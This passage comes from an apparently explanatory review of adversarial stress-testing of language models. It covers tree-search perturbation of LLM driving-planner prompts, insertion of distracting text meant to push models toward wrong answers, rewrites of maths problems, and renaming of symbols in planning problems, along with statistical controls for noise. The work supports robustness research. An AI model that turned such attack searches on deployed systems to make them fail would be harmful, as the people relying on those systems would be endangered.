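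In this method, a program called the adversary controls everything uncertain in the simulation, such as wind, sensor noise and the movements of other aircraft. At each time step, it picks a disturbance and the system responds. It searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent, so the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, two gusts of wind that each have a 10% chance of occurring have a 1% chance of both occurring.

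They include probability because a search that ignores it can almost always find a failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane too late for any driver to avoid a crash. Finding this crash in a test would reveal little about the driver.

The method treats the system as a black box, so it works on software too complex to analyse mathematically but can't prove that a system has no failures. Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for failures that occur in only one. They used it to compare ACAS X with the system it was replacing.

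### Monte Carlo tree search

The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length, so the adversary can't try them all. Monte Carlo tree search builds only part of the tree of sequences and spends most of its effort on the branches that look promising. One round works like this:

1. Start at the top of the tree and move down, choosing a branch at each point by its average reward so far and by how rarely the search has tried it.
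2. On reaching a point with untried actions, add one of them as a new branch.
3. Continue from there with random actions until the sequence ends. This part is called a rollout.
4. Add up the rewards and update the average of every branch along the path.

A common rule for the first step picks the branch with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the branch's average reward, n is the number of times the search has taken it, N is the number of visits to the point where it starts, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a point 10 times. It took one branch 8 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and another twice, with an average of 0.4. The first branch scores 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14 and the second 0.4 + 1.07 = 1.47, so the search tries the second again. Two visits are too few to rule it out.

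With thousands of possible actions, the search could spend all its time trying actions for the first time. Lee and colleagues therefore used progressive widening, a variant that adds new branches only as the number of visits grows.

### One iteration in the driving task

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the aircraft system with a language model that drives a car on a simulated highway. The model's prompt lists the position, speed, acceleration and lane of its car and of the five nearest vehicles, and usually includes three worked examples of earlier decisions. The model chooses one of five actions: move left, move right, keep going, accelerate or decelerate.

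The program freezes the traffic at one moment and changes only the prompt. The adversary can apply nine perturbations. Two set the driving style. The conservative one says "Drive safely and avoid collisions", and the aggressive one asks the model to drive fast when that is safe. Four each remove one kind of reading (position, speed, acceleration or lane). The last three remove the worked examples, add a little random noise to the readings, and shuffle the order of the vehicles and their details.

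Here is one iteration, with invented replies:

1. The search chooses a perturbation. The prompt already asks for a conservative style, and the search now removes the speed readings.
2. The program generates N prompts with these settings, where N is 5. The five prompts are identical unless the settings include noise or shuffling.
3. The model answers each prompt once. It decelerates three times and moves left twice.
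4. The program scores the five actions for disagreement. With the entropy score defined below, the result is 0.42.
5. The adversary's reward is the change in score. If the previous setting scored 0.31, the reward is 0.11.

The program stores the five actions, so returning to the same setting requires no new calls to the model. Because each reward is the change in score from the previous setting, the rewards along a path add up to the score of its last setting. A path with scores of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.83 has a total reward of 0.31 + 0.11 + 0.41 = 0.83.

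The nine perturbations produce 240 settings. There are two driving styles, and the examples, noise and shuffling can each be on or off, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. At least one of the four kinds of reading has to remain, which leaves 2⁴ − 1 = 15 sets of readings, and 16 × 15 = 240. Sampling the model five times at every setting for each of 20 traffic scenarios takes 20 × 240 × 5 = 24,000 calls. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated that this would cost $95 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at September 2025 prices.

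That is less than $5 per scenario, so a program could simply test all 240 settings, as Xu and colleagues did with single words. The tree makes the problem look larger than it is because many paths lead to the same setting. Chakraborty and colleagues count 17,320 possible sequences of perturbations, but their formula includes sequences that remove all four kinds of reading, and without those there are 12,232.

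Unlike events in an aircraft encounter, where an early gust changes what can happen next, the perturbations here can be applied in any order. Removing position and then speed gives the same prompt as removing speed and then position. Tree search would be more useful with a longer list of perturbations. Ten more on/off perturbations would raise the number of settings to about 246,000.

### Three scores for the same five actions

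The study uses three scores, and the choice between them affects what the search looks for. The first, normalised entropy, is the entropy of the model's choices divided by its largest possible value, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the votes split three to two, the entropy is 0.97 bits. The maximum with five actions is 2.32 bits, so the score is 0.42.

The second score, which Chakraborty and colleagues call action diversity, multiplies the shares of samples that did not choose each action:

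D = Π (1 − pₐ) / 0.8⁵

Here pₐ is the share of samples in which the model chose action a. The divisor, about 0.328, is the product's largest possible value. If the samples split 3–2 between two actions, the three unused actions each contribute a factor of 1, so the result is 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.328 = 0.73.

Five samples can divide between five actions in only seven ways:

| Votes for each action chosen | Normalised entropy | Action diversity |
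|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 3, 2 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two scores rank the seven cases in the same order but can differ in how unstable they rate a given case. With a cut-off of 0.5, for example, the 3–2 split is unstable by action diversity and stable by entropy. The choice of score also affects the adversary's incentives. Turning a unanimous vote into a 3–2 split earns 73% of the maximum reward under action diversity but less than half under entropy, so the entropy reward leaves more to gain from spreading the votes over more actions.

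The third score is the average reward that the driving simulator gives the five actions, with the sign reversed, so it doesn't measure disagreement. The simulator rewards speed and penalises collisions. If all five samples accelerate and this would cause a crash with a reward of −0.5, the score is 0.5, while entropy and action diversity are both 0. The score can therefore find confident mistakes that the other two miss. But it requires a simulator that can assign a reward to every action, and it measures reward only one step ahead.

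### What the trees contained

Before running the search, Chakraborty and colleagues made some of the changes by hand and tested four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Shuffling the details made the models change their decisions far more often, with or without noise. Worked examples made Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) more consistent. DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion) was more consistent than Llama but too slow for the main experiment.

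The main experiment used trees for the other three models in 20 traffic scenarios each. The full trees covered nearly all of the 240 settings. Two kinds of partial tree covered about a quarter of them, one with the full depth of seven perturbations and the other with a depth of five. For searches guided by entropy, the table gives the share of visited settings in which the five samples contained at least three different actions.

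| Model | Full tree | Deep partial tree | Shallow partial tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Dolphin 3.0, 8 billion | 53% | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 24% | 18% | 27% |

The paper concludes from results like these that a partial tree can efficiently stand in for a full one. That is reasonable for estimating how often a model is undecided, but the numbers are disappointing for a search meant to find bad settings. A random quarter of the settings would be expected to have the same share with three or more actions as the full tree, and the guided searches did about as well. They may have had too few rounds to benefit from earlier results, since the deep trees used 64 rounds to visit about 60 settings.

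Chakraborty and colleagues' revised paper adds two random searches on Qwen as baselines. One draws settings at random from the list of 240, and the other builds a tree but chooses each perturbation at random. The guided search visits about 120 settings per scenario in this comparison. An average full tree for Qwen had about 55 settings with three or more actions, so drawing 120 at random should find about 28 of them. The tree search has to find clearly more than that to justify its complexity.

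The individual trees are more informative than the totals. In one scenario, Llama had an action diversity of 0.88 with the conservative style and no worked examples. Shuffling the details reduced this to 0, because all five samples gave the same action, decelerate. Removing the lane readings as well raised it to 0.94. With only five samples per setting, some of this variation could be chance. If the swings are real, they support using tree search, because a greedy search would have rejected the shuffle and never reached the prompt that scored 0.94.

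Removing information can also make a model's choices more consistent. In the same scenario, with an aggressive style, noise and no position or acceleration readings, Llama's action diversity was 0.78. When the lane readings were removed too, Llama chose to accelerate in all five samples. This agreement is hardly reassuring, since the prompt contained less information about the traffic.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) reports similarly irregular effects on the accuracy of newer models. When the test hid a small to moderate part of the environment, GPT-5.2 did much worse, whereas Gemini 3 Pro held up fairly well and improved at intermediate levels of hiding.

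Qwen's results also suggest that a model can be fairly decided in each setting and still depend heavily on the setting. Chakraborty and colleagues pooled all the actions in each of Qwen's shallow trees and found a median entropy of 1.80 bits, out of a possible 2.32. The average entropy within a setting could be at most about 1.3 bits, because about three quarters of the settings produced no more than two different actions, which limits their entropy to 0.97 bits. The rest of the spread must come from Qwen choosing different actions in different settings, which, in the terms used for word swaps, are flips more than collapses.

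A good driver would show some of these differences too. A request for aggressive driving should sometimes change the decision, and choosing an action is harder without knowing the other cars' speeds. Shuffling is the clearest case of a change that should have no effect. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that engineers need to know about the other cases too, because sensors fail. They suggest that a model that acts at random without speed readings should hand control to a human or a safer program, or be trained to choose cautious actions. This seems right, because a driver who is unsure about the traffic should slow down every time rather than pick a different action on each attempt.

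### Lunar landing and robot navigation

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried the method on two other tasks with Qwen, and they describe this work as preliminary.

In the lunar landing task, the model fires one of three thrusters or none, while random wind pushes the spacecraft. The search used the simulator's reward, since the aim was to find bad actions. In the paper's example, removing the position readings consistently led to poor rewards. This is unsurprising because the spacecraft has to land at a given point and the model no longer had the spacecraft's position.

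In the navigation task, a robot has to cross an area with 20 moving people. The model outputs a velocity, which can take any value, so the score is the average distance between pairs of sampled velocities rather than a count of votes. If three samples were (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the distances would be 0, 1.41 and 1.41, for a score of 0.94. Many of the changed prompts led the model to choose velocities that pointed away from the goal or towards people, or that exceeded the speed limit.

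The score doesn't distinguish these errors from harmless variety. A model that alternates between sending a robot to the left and right of a person gets a high score even if both routes are safe. A model that steers the robot straight at the person every time scores 0, because its answer never changes.

### Can a stored tree predict uncertainty on the road?

Chakraborty and colleagues claim that trees built in advance can help identify, in real time, situations where a model is likely to be uncertain. This would be valuable because looking up a stored tree is much faster than sampling a model repeatedly in moving traffic.

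To predict whether the model will be uncertain in a new scenario, their program finds the stored scenario with the most similar description. It takes the five settings that caused the least uncertainty there and predicts uncertainty if the stored actions for those settings vary too much. To check the prediction, they ran the model in the new scenario with the same five settings and counted the model as uncertain if it chose three or more different actions.

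The table shows how well the predictions ranked uncertain moments above certain ones, where 0.5 is again the score expected by chance. In each cell, the first number is for trees built with entropy and the second for trees built with action diversity.

| Model | Full tree | Deep partial tree | Shallow partial tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.63, 0.64 | 0.45, 0.47 | 0.88, 0.52 |
| Dolphin | 0.56, 0.59 | 0.73, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.57 |
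| Qwen | 0.85, 0.70 | 0.69, 0.87 | 0.73, 0.65 |

Qwen averages 0.75, which is useful but far from reliable. Several results for Llama and Dolphin are at or near chance. The best kind of tree changes with the model and the score, so an engineer could not have known beforehand which kind to trust.

The test was also small. The reported percentages fit totals of 33 moments for Llama, 60 for Dolphin and 45 for Qwen. Llama was certain in only three to six of its 33 moments, depending on the tree. The 100% false-positive rate for one of Llama's deep trees apparently means three false alarms in three certain moments. With so few certain moments, the difference between 0.88 and 0.45 could easily be noise.

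The test also doesn't measure uncertainty on ordinary prompts, and a larger sample would not fix that. It checks whether settings that produced low uncertainty in one scenario also do so in a similar one. If the program pools the actions from all five settings, as the description suggests, a model could count as uncertain because its actions differ between settings, even if its uncertainty is low within each one.

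The stored trees were better for influencing a model than for predicting its behaviour. In new scenarios, settings that had caused high uncertainty in a stored tree tended to cause it again, most clearly for Qwen. Chakraborty and colleagues then had Qwen drive ten simulated episodes with prompts chosen from the trees. When they chose by entropy, driving reward did not differ significantly between prompts meant to cause high uncertainty and prompts meant to cause low uncertainty. This is one of the few direct tests of whether an undecided model performs worse, but ten episodes are too few to rule out an effect.

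When Chakraborty and colleagues chose prompts by the simulator's reward, the supposedly good prompts earned high rewards at individual steps but also led to crashes because the car was going too fast. Prompts meant to cause crashes didn't do so consistently. The researchers attribute this to the small number of stored scenarios, since a new situation may not resemble any of the 20.

### Likely failures and possible ones

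The Illinois study uses the adaptive stress testing framework but drops the search for likely failures, which Lee and colleagues considered central. Its reward is the score after a perturbation minus the score before it, with no term for how probable the perturbation is.

Suppose that speed readings fail once in 100 prompts and position readings fail independently once in 10,000. Removing only the speed gives a 3–2 split, with an entropy of 0.42. Removing both gives five different actions, with an entropy of 1. The Illinois search ranks the second setting higher, although it would occur only once in a million prompts. If both settings counted as failures, the original method would rank the first higher because it is 10,000 times as likely. For estimating risk, this difference in likelihood may matter more than the difference in entropy.

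Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that their reward treats all sensor removals equally, and they suggest penalizing rare ones. This is feasible for sensors because engineers can measure failure rates, but a rarity penalty makes less sense for changes in wording. In a real car, software would assemble the prompt from a fixed template, so the order of the details, the driving style and the worked examples would stay the same unless a developer changed them. Results about these changes are useful for choosing a template, but the changes wouldn't happen by chance on the road.

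### Searches in which a language model writes the changes

Chakraborty and colleagues had to write a new prompt-generating program for each of their three tasks. Other searches don't need one because they use a language model to write the changes.

*Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; later retitled *Adaptive Distraction*) adds irrelevant but coherent text to multiple-choice questions. It gives the example of a customer who buries a refund request in a story about discovering products through influencers. Real users write like this, so the added text is more natural than most word swaps.

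One model, the proxy, writes the additions, and another, the victim, answers the questions. For every wrong option, the proxy receives the question and both answers, and adds text meant to make the victim choose the wrong one. A question with three wrong options therefore has three branches. The program discards an addition if a classifier finds that it changes the meaning or if it makes the question too long. It then samples several answers from the victim and calculates r, the share that are correct. If r is 0, the search has succeeded and saves the question. Otherwise, the question joins a queue with the value

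V = exp(α / r) × depth^(−γ)

where depth is the number of levels down the tree. Huang and colleagues set α to 2 and γ to 1. A question at depth 2 that the victim gets right half the time has a value of e⁴ / 2, or about 27. One at depth 4 that it gets right a quarter of the time has a value of e⁸ / 4, or about 745. The program always expands the question with the highest value, so it follows the victim's growing indecision towards a wrong answer. The penalty for depth is weak compared with the exponential.

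This ranking works only if the victim's answers vary between samples. At the near-zero temperature that Huang and colleagues used for evaluation, r would almost always be 0 or 1, which would provide little information to guide the search.

Huang and colleagues rejected Monte Carlo tree search as unnecessarily complex. They argue that the number of wrong options fixes the number of branches, so there is no need to balance exploring new branches against pursuing good ones. This argument isn't fully convincing, because a search with a fixed number of branches still has to decide which to pursue, and an estimate of r from a few samples can be wrong. However, their queue keeps the unexpanded questions, so the program can return to them when a promising branch stops improving.

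They tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, on four sets of questions about general knowledge, science, common sense and misconceptions. Accuracy fell by about 45% on average. Adding instructions to the prompt on how to handle distractions helped only a little, but further training on examples with distractions made the models considerably more robust.

The 45% comes from selected questions and additions, so it doesn't measure how much a typical rambling question lowers a model's accuracy. Before the search, a classifier removes questions on which it is unlikely to succeed, such as one about the world's highest mountain. The search then keeps the additions that succeed. The proxy is also given the wrong answer to promote, whereas a customer who mentions influencers isn't trying to mislead anyone. A good control would add equally long irrelevant passages that the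 proxy generated without access to the answers.

*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to mathematics. Its program, MaSTer, rewrites a problem over several rounds until the model under test fails, checking after each rewrite that the meaning is the same. It produces a new set of variants for each model, which reduces the risk that the model has already seen them in training. As with the distracting additions, training on the variants made models more robust.

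Both searches rely on a model or classifier to judge whether the meaning has stayed the same, and it can be wrong. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) describes a search that largely avoids this problem by changing the names in planning problems. A puzzle about stacking blocks, for example, could use unrelated words for the blocks and the actions. A conventional solver finds the same plan whatever the names are, so consistent renaming doesn't change the correct answer. The search looks for the names that most reduce planners' performance, and it made even strong language-model planners fail. The results are good evidence that these models rely on familiar words as well as on the logic of the problem, though hardly anyone would describe a real task in such words.

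## Random rewording, repeated runs and changed scoring as controls

A model that samples its replies can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a scoring program can mark a right answer wrong because of its phrasing. The searches described so far treat a changed answer as a sign that an edit had an effect, so they don't separate the edit's effect from this ordinary variation. To do that, a researcher has to measure the variation and subtract it.

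### The same prompt ten times

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, measured how much ChatGPT's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. They collected 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals. For each hypothesis, they asked ChatGPT ten times, in the same words, whether it was true, and counted an answer as right if it matched the article's findings.

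| | GPT-3.5, mid-2024 | GPT-5 mini, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |

Of the hypotheses, 13.2% got unstable answers. Cicek and colleagues stress that more than a quarter got at least one wrong answer in 2025, but about half of these got ten wrong answers, which is a consistent error rather than instability.

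The repeated runs give a baseline for experiments with edited prompts. Suppose a researcher runs each of the 719 prompts once, changes a word, runs it again and counts the changed answers. If a hypothesis gets k right answers in ten runs, the chance that two of those runs disagree is k(10 − k)/45, which is 20% when k is 1 or 9 and 56% when k is 5. Since 13.2% of hypotheses are in the unstable group, two runs of identical prompts would disagree on between 2.6% and 7.3% of all hypotheses. An edit that seemed to flip 5% of the answers might therefore have had no effect.

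Low variation isn't necessarily a good sign, because a model that always answered "true" would be perfectly consistent. GPT-5 mini was right only 16.4% of the time when an article's data had not supported a hypothesis, so it had a strong tendency to answer "true".

If the ten runs were independent draws from one unchanged system, none should be systematically more accurate than the others. In 2024, a test for such differences gave p = 0.002. That could be a coincidence, but the service may also have changed between runs. Alternating between original and edited prompts protects against this, because any drift then affects both equally.

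### Stable answers that depend on the wording

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) reports a case where answers barely varied between runs, but one model's answers varied greatly between wordings of the prompt. Riasat gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of statistics on gene activity and asked them to select the genes that differed most between two conditions. A standard statistical program, DESeq2, provided the reference answer. Each model answered each prompt ten times.

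Riasat measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in at least one. When the models had to choose 20 genes from a set of borderline cases, all three returned the same genes on every run, an index of 1.00. Riasat then compared the lists produced by two similar wordings of a request for a ranked list of 20. The index was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini 3 and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5. If every list had 20 genes, GPT-5.2's two lists shared 17 genes and Gemini 3's shared 3.

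Sampling noise can't explain Gemini's result, because each wording gave highly stable lists on its own. Whether Gemini made a mistake is less clear. As Riasat acknowledges, the two prompts differed slightly in whether they emphasised statistical significance or the size of the effect, and a human analyst might also rank the genes differently for that reason. One could check by using conventional software to compute the right list for each prompt.

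Claude's perfect agreement is also hard to interpret. Its selections had no overlap with the reference even when it was simply asked to list every gene below a significance threshold, and in another ranking task it returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table. Its lists may have agreed only because they didn't depend on the table. A model of that generation should be able to find the rows below a threshold, so there may have been a problem with how it received the data.

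A single pair of wordings can't show how much answers vary with wording in general. That requires a larger set, preferably one that nobody selected for its effect.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to paraphrase the instructions of six benchmarks into 12 templates, then tested seven models on all the templates. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They always output the most probable next token.

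Hua and colleagues scored the results in two ways. The rigid method compared the probabilities of the answer options in multiple-choice tests and matched the text of free answers by fixed rules. For the other method, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and had it judge whether the reply had the right meaning.

The choice of method made a huge difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2 (9 billion parameters) ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, with an average correlation between templates of 0.92 instead of 0.30. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points under the judge, but twelve values that far apart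 would have a standard deviation of at least 3 points. The range may be a misprint for 1.7.)

Scoring a model by the probabilities of the option letters at the start of its reply fails when a template leads it to begin with other words, such as "The answer is". Those probabilities are then a poor guide to the answer it would give. Liu and Chu's measurements of template effects may include this artefact.

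Fixed scoring rules can work well if they recognise equivalent answers. For a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues used a scorer that simplifies expressions before comparing them, and the rankings were about as consistent as with the judge (0.96 for both).

Scoring errors still affect tests of current models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 trivia questions. Exact matching marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers and 12 of Sonnet's as wrong. An audit found that four of the 14 and three of the 12 were right, and it excluded one disputed question about the origin of French fries. About a third of the apparent errors were not clear errors. In an experiment with edited prompts, exact matching could record a flip when the model had only reworded its answer.

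Hua and colleagues' own human check shows that scoring doesn't explain all the differences between templates. They took 50 questions from each benchmark and had people mark one model's answers under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same every time for 73% of the questions. The template affected whether the answer was right for the other 27%, and for 48% of the graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues nevertheless treat the 73% as evidence that templates have minimal impact.

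With 12 templates, the verdict on each question has many chances to change, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to an average. On ARC-Challenge, the verdict changed at least once for 14% of the questions. The average case can be estimated from the paper's agreement statistic. Gemma-2 was right about 90% of the time, so two unrelated sets of verdicts would disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the questions. The verdicts had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77, so the actual disagreement was 23% of this chance level. Two randomly chosen templates therefore gave different verdicts on about 4% of the questions, provided the 50 questions were typical.

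### Steady averages and unsteady answers

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words of random letters in front of each question and left the instructions unchanged. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered each question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, using ten different nonsense texts.

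A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, also graded the answers, so rigid matching can't explain the results. Average accuracy usually changed little. For GPT-5.5, it changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark.

An average can stay the same while individual results change a lot. Suppose a model gets each of ten questions right 80% of the time. When nonsense is added before each question, accuracy rises to 100% on five of them and falls to 60% on the other five. The average is still 80%, but accuracy on every question has changed by 20 points. Zhang and colleagues call the average size of these changes, ignoring their direction, *instability*. They also measure *worst-tail degradation*, the average fall among the 10% of questions with the largest falls.

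Both measures would be above zero even if the nonsense had no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time under both conditions, two sets of 20 runs will still differ by about 13 points on average. Picking the worst tenth increases the difference further, because it favours questions with unlucky runs. Zhang and colleagues estimated this inflation by repeatedly drawing imaginary "before" and "after" groups from the runs without nonsense. They call the average result the noise floor and subtract it.

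On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, GPT-5.5 appeared to lose 20.6 points on its worst tenth of questions. The noise floor was 10.6 points, so about half of the apparent loss was ordinary variation. Mistral Large 3 appeared to lose 56.5 points, with a noise floor of only 9.2. It was the most fragile model, with an adjusted loss of about 50 points in the worst tenth on three of the four benchmarks.

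Even ten tokens of nonsense had a noticeable effect. The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 between models on MMLU-Pro. Two halves of the same model's runs had an average correlation of 0.73, so noise doesn't explain the lack of correlation between models. A list of dangerous questions for one model would therefore be almost useless for another.

Most of the models answered without reasoning, and the rest used the lowest reasoning setting, so the results probably overstate the effect on products that let a model reason. Having GPT-4.1 work step by step reduced its worst-tenth loss on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points. A little reasoning also made GPT-5.4 much steadier, but raising the effort from medium to high did not reduce its worst-case losses further.

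Assistant training seems to have increased this kind of instability. For Gemma 4 (12 billion parameters), the worst-tenth loss was 24.5 points in the base model and 40.7 in the instruction-tuned version. By contrast, Qin and colleagues found that instruction tuning made word interactions more stable under changes in formatting. The effect of tuning varies, so it is unsafe to assume that chat models are always less sensitive than base models.

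The measurements in the two papers don't conflict. Both groups found fairly steady averages when a capable judge did the scoring, and both found individual questions where the result changed. They disagree about which finding matters. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be mostly an artefact, which is reasonable if the aim is to rank models by average accuracy. That conclusion doesn't help a user who asks one of the questions where the result changes.

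Part of the remaining variation in either study could come from the judge. In Hua and colleagues' study, the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers had a standard deviation of 2 points across templates when the model judged them itself, and 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini judged them.

### Rewording the request for confidence

Researchers studying confidence can reword the prompt used to get the answer or the one used to get the model's confidence in it, and the choice matters a good deal.

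Xia and colleagues tested ten methods of estimating confidence on 11 models. They worded the instruction ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Their robustness score is 1 minus the average standard deviation of confidence across the ten wordings. On science questions, stated confidence scored 0.99 and token probabilities scored 0.94, or average standard deviations of 1 and 6 percentage points.

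These scores are less reassuring than they look because they include only the prompts that led to equivalent answers, and Obadinma and Zhu found that confidence tended to change most when the answer did. Stated confidence also barely responded to the answer's meaning. Answers with different meanings differed in confidence by only about 3 points more than equivalent answers did. A model that gives "95%" almost every time will appear stable when the prompt is reworded.

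Stated confidence varied more when Xia and colleagues reworded the request for confidence than when they reworded the request for the answer. Its robustness was 0.913 in the first case and 0.986 in the second, so the standard deviation was almost 9 points in the first case, about six times as large as in the second. A search that reports a 10-point fall in stated confidence should show that the fall also appears when the request for confidence is worded differently.

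*Look It Up* (Kale, 2026), a study of how models use web search, includes a small check of this kind on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. Across 100 questions, the confidence stated under one wording correlated with the confidence stated under another at between 0.84 and 0.88, with and without web search. A correlation of 0.86 means that the scores from one wording account for 74% of the variation in the scores from the other.

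Whether a correlation of 0.86 between wordings is high depends on how closely two runs with the same wording agree. If their correlation were 0.90, the correlation between wordings after removing run-to-run noise would be 0.86/0.90, or about 0.96, and the wording would hardly matter. Correlation also ignores shifts that affect all scores equally. If the second wording lowered every score by 20 points, the correlation would be perfect, but many answers could fall below the threshold for sending a case to a human.

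*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies the components that inflate stated confidence in Qwen2.5-3B, using four wordings of the request. Six to eight of the ten most important components under each new wording were the same as under the original. But the average effect was about three times as large under one wording as under another (10.63 compared with 3.35). In this small model, the wording seems to change the strength of a mostly shared mechanism.

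The wording can also change which measure of confidence looks better. Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probabilities in 20 combinations of model and dataset, keeping the answers fixed. When they read the token probabilities after the bare question, the two measures' calibration errors differed by 0.304 on average. Reading them after the prompt that had produced the answer changed this difference by 0.287 and reversed which measure was better in 8 of the 20 combinations.

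The instruction caused most of this shift. Replacing the plain question with a request for a short answer made a large difference, while moving the label "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference. A bare question is therefore not a neutral baseline. If only the edited prompt contains an instruction, comparing it with the original measures the combined effect of the instruction and the edit.

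Kim and Kang also supplied answers and asked the models to rate them. On trivia questions, changing one accepted form of a correct answer to the dataset's standard form raised stated confidence by 11 points on average. Across all the datasets, confidence differed by only about 6 points between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that chat models were more confident in an answer when the prompt attributed it to them than when it attributed the same answer to the user. A control therefore has to keep the answer's meaning, form and supposed source fixed.

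### How many prompts look unstable by chance

A search that tests many prompts will find some that look unstable even if none of them makes any difference. Suppose that in each of the 240 settings of the driving study, the model takes its usual action 90% of the time and one other action 10% of the time. Call each sample with the less common action a dissent. The chance of at least two dissents in five samples is

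1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 1 − 0.5905 − 0.3281 ≈ 0.081

That is 8.1% of 240 settings, or about 20:

| Dissents in five samples | Probability | Expected number of settings out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 142 |
| 1 | 32.8% | 79 |
| 2 | 7.3% | 17.5 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.9 |
| 4 or 5 | 0.05% | 0.1 |

The settings are identical in this example, so all 20 are false alarms. The actual number would usually be between about 11 and 28. There is also an 87% chance that at least one setting has three or more dissents, enough to make the unusual action look like the model's preferred one. A researcher who saw only that setting might report a flip.

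A guided search can make the problem worse because it concentrates on the area around prompts that scored well, including those that scored well by luck. If the program also stores and reuses its samples, as the driving study's does, it never corrects a lucky score.

The same thing can happen when a model really is undecided. Suppose it chooses between three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in every setting. All three will appear in about 51% of sets of five samples. The search would correctly find that the model is undecided, but it would wrongly suggest that about half the settings cause more indecision than the rest.

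### Retesting with fresh samples

The remedy is to discard the samples that led the search to select a prompt and draw new samples for that prompt. In the example with 10% dissent, the 20 selected settings averaged 42% dissent in their original samples but would average 10% in new ones.

The number of new samples needed per setting depends on how many candidates there are. Suppose each candidate setting gets 20 new samples and passes if seven or more of them are dissents. A setting with a true dissent rate of 10% has a 0.24% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 20 such settings passes is about 5%. A setting with a true rate of 40% passes 75% of the time. Retesting 20 settings takes 400 calls, in addition to the 1,200 for the original samples. Taking 20 samples in all 240 settings from the start would take 4,800 calls.

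Zhang and colleagues used a similar method as a second check. They randomly split each question's runs in half, used one half to select the worst tenth of the questions, and measured the loss on those questions in the other half. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results over 200 random splits.

| Model and benchmark | Apparent loss in the worst tenth | Noise floor | Loss in the separate half |
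|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 20.6 | 10.6 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 36.8 | 10.6 | 29.0 |
| Mistral Large 3, MMLU-Pro | 56.5 | 9.2 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graduate science | 26.1 | 18.4 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 16.9 | 12.6 | 5.3 |

The share that survived was 92% for Mistral Large 3 on MMLU-Pro but only 31% for GPT-5.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, so no single percentage reduction works for every claim of fragility. In all five rows, the loss in the separate half is a little higher than the apparent loss minus the noise floor. Subtracting the whole floor probably removes too much, because a question with a large real loss can fall in the worst tenth with less bad luck.

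Using the same runs twice can mislead in other ways. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model's answers change more on questions where it was already uncertain. The correlation was strong when they measured uncertainty and change on the same runs, but it fell to 0.21 when they used separate runs. A model's uncertainty without the nonsense in the prompt therefore does predict which answers will change, but only weakly.

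If a model always outputs the most probable token, running the same prompt again will usually reproduce the failure, so the researcher learns little from it. The researcher then has to retest with new prompts that keep the edit but change something unimportant, such as the wording of another sentence. If a damaging synonym no longer causes the failure after the researcher rephrases the instruction, the failure depends on the rest of the prompt as well as the synonym.

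### Random edits with an equal budget

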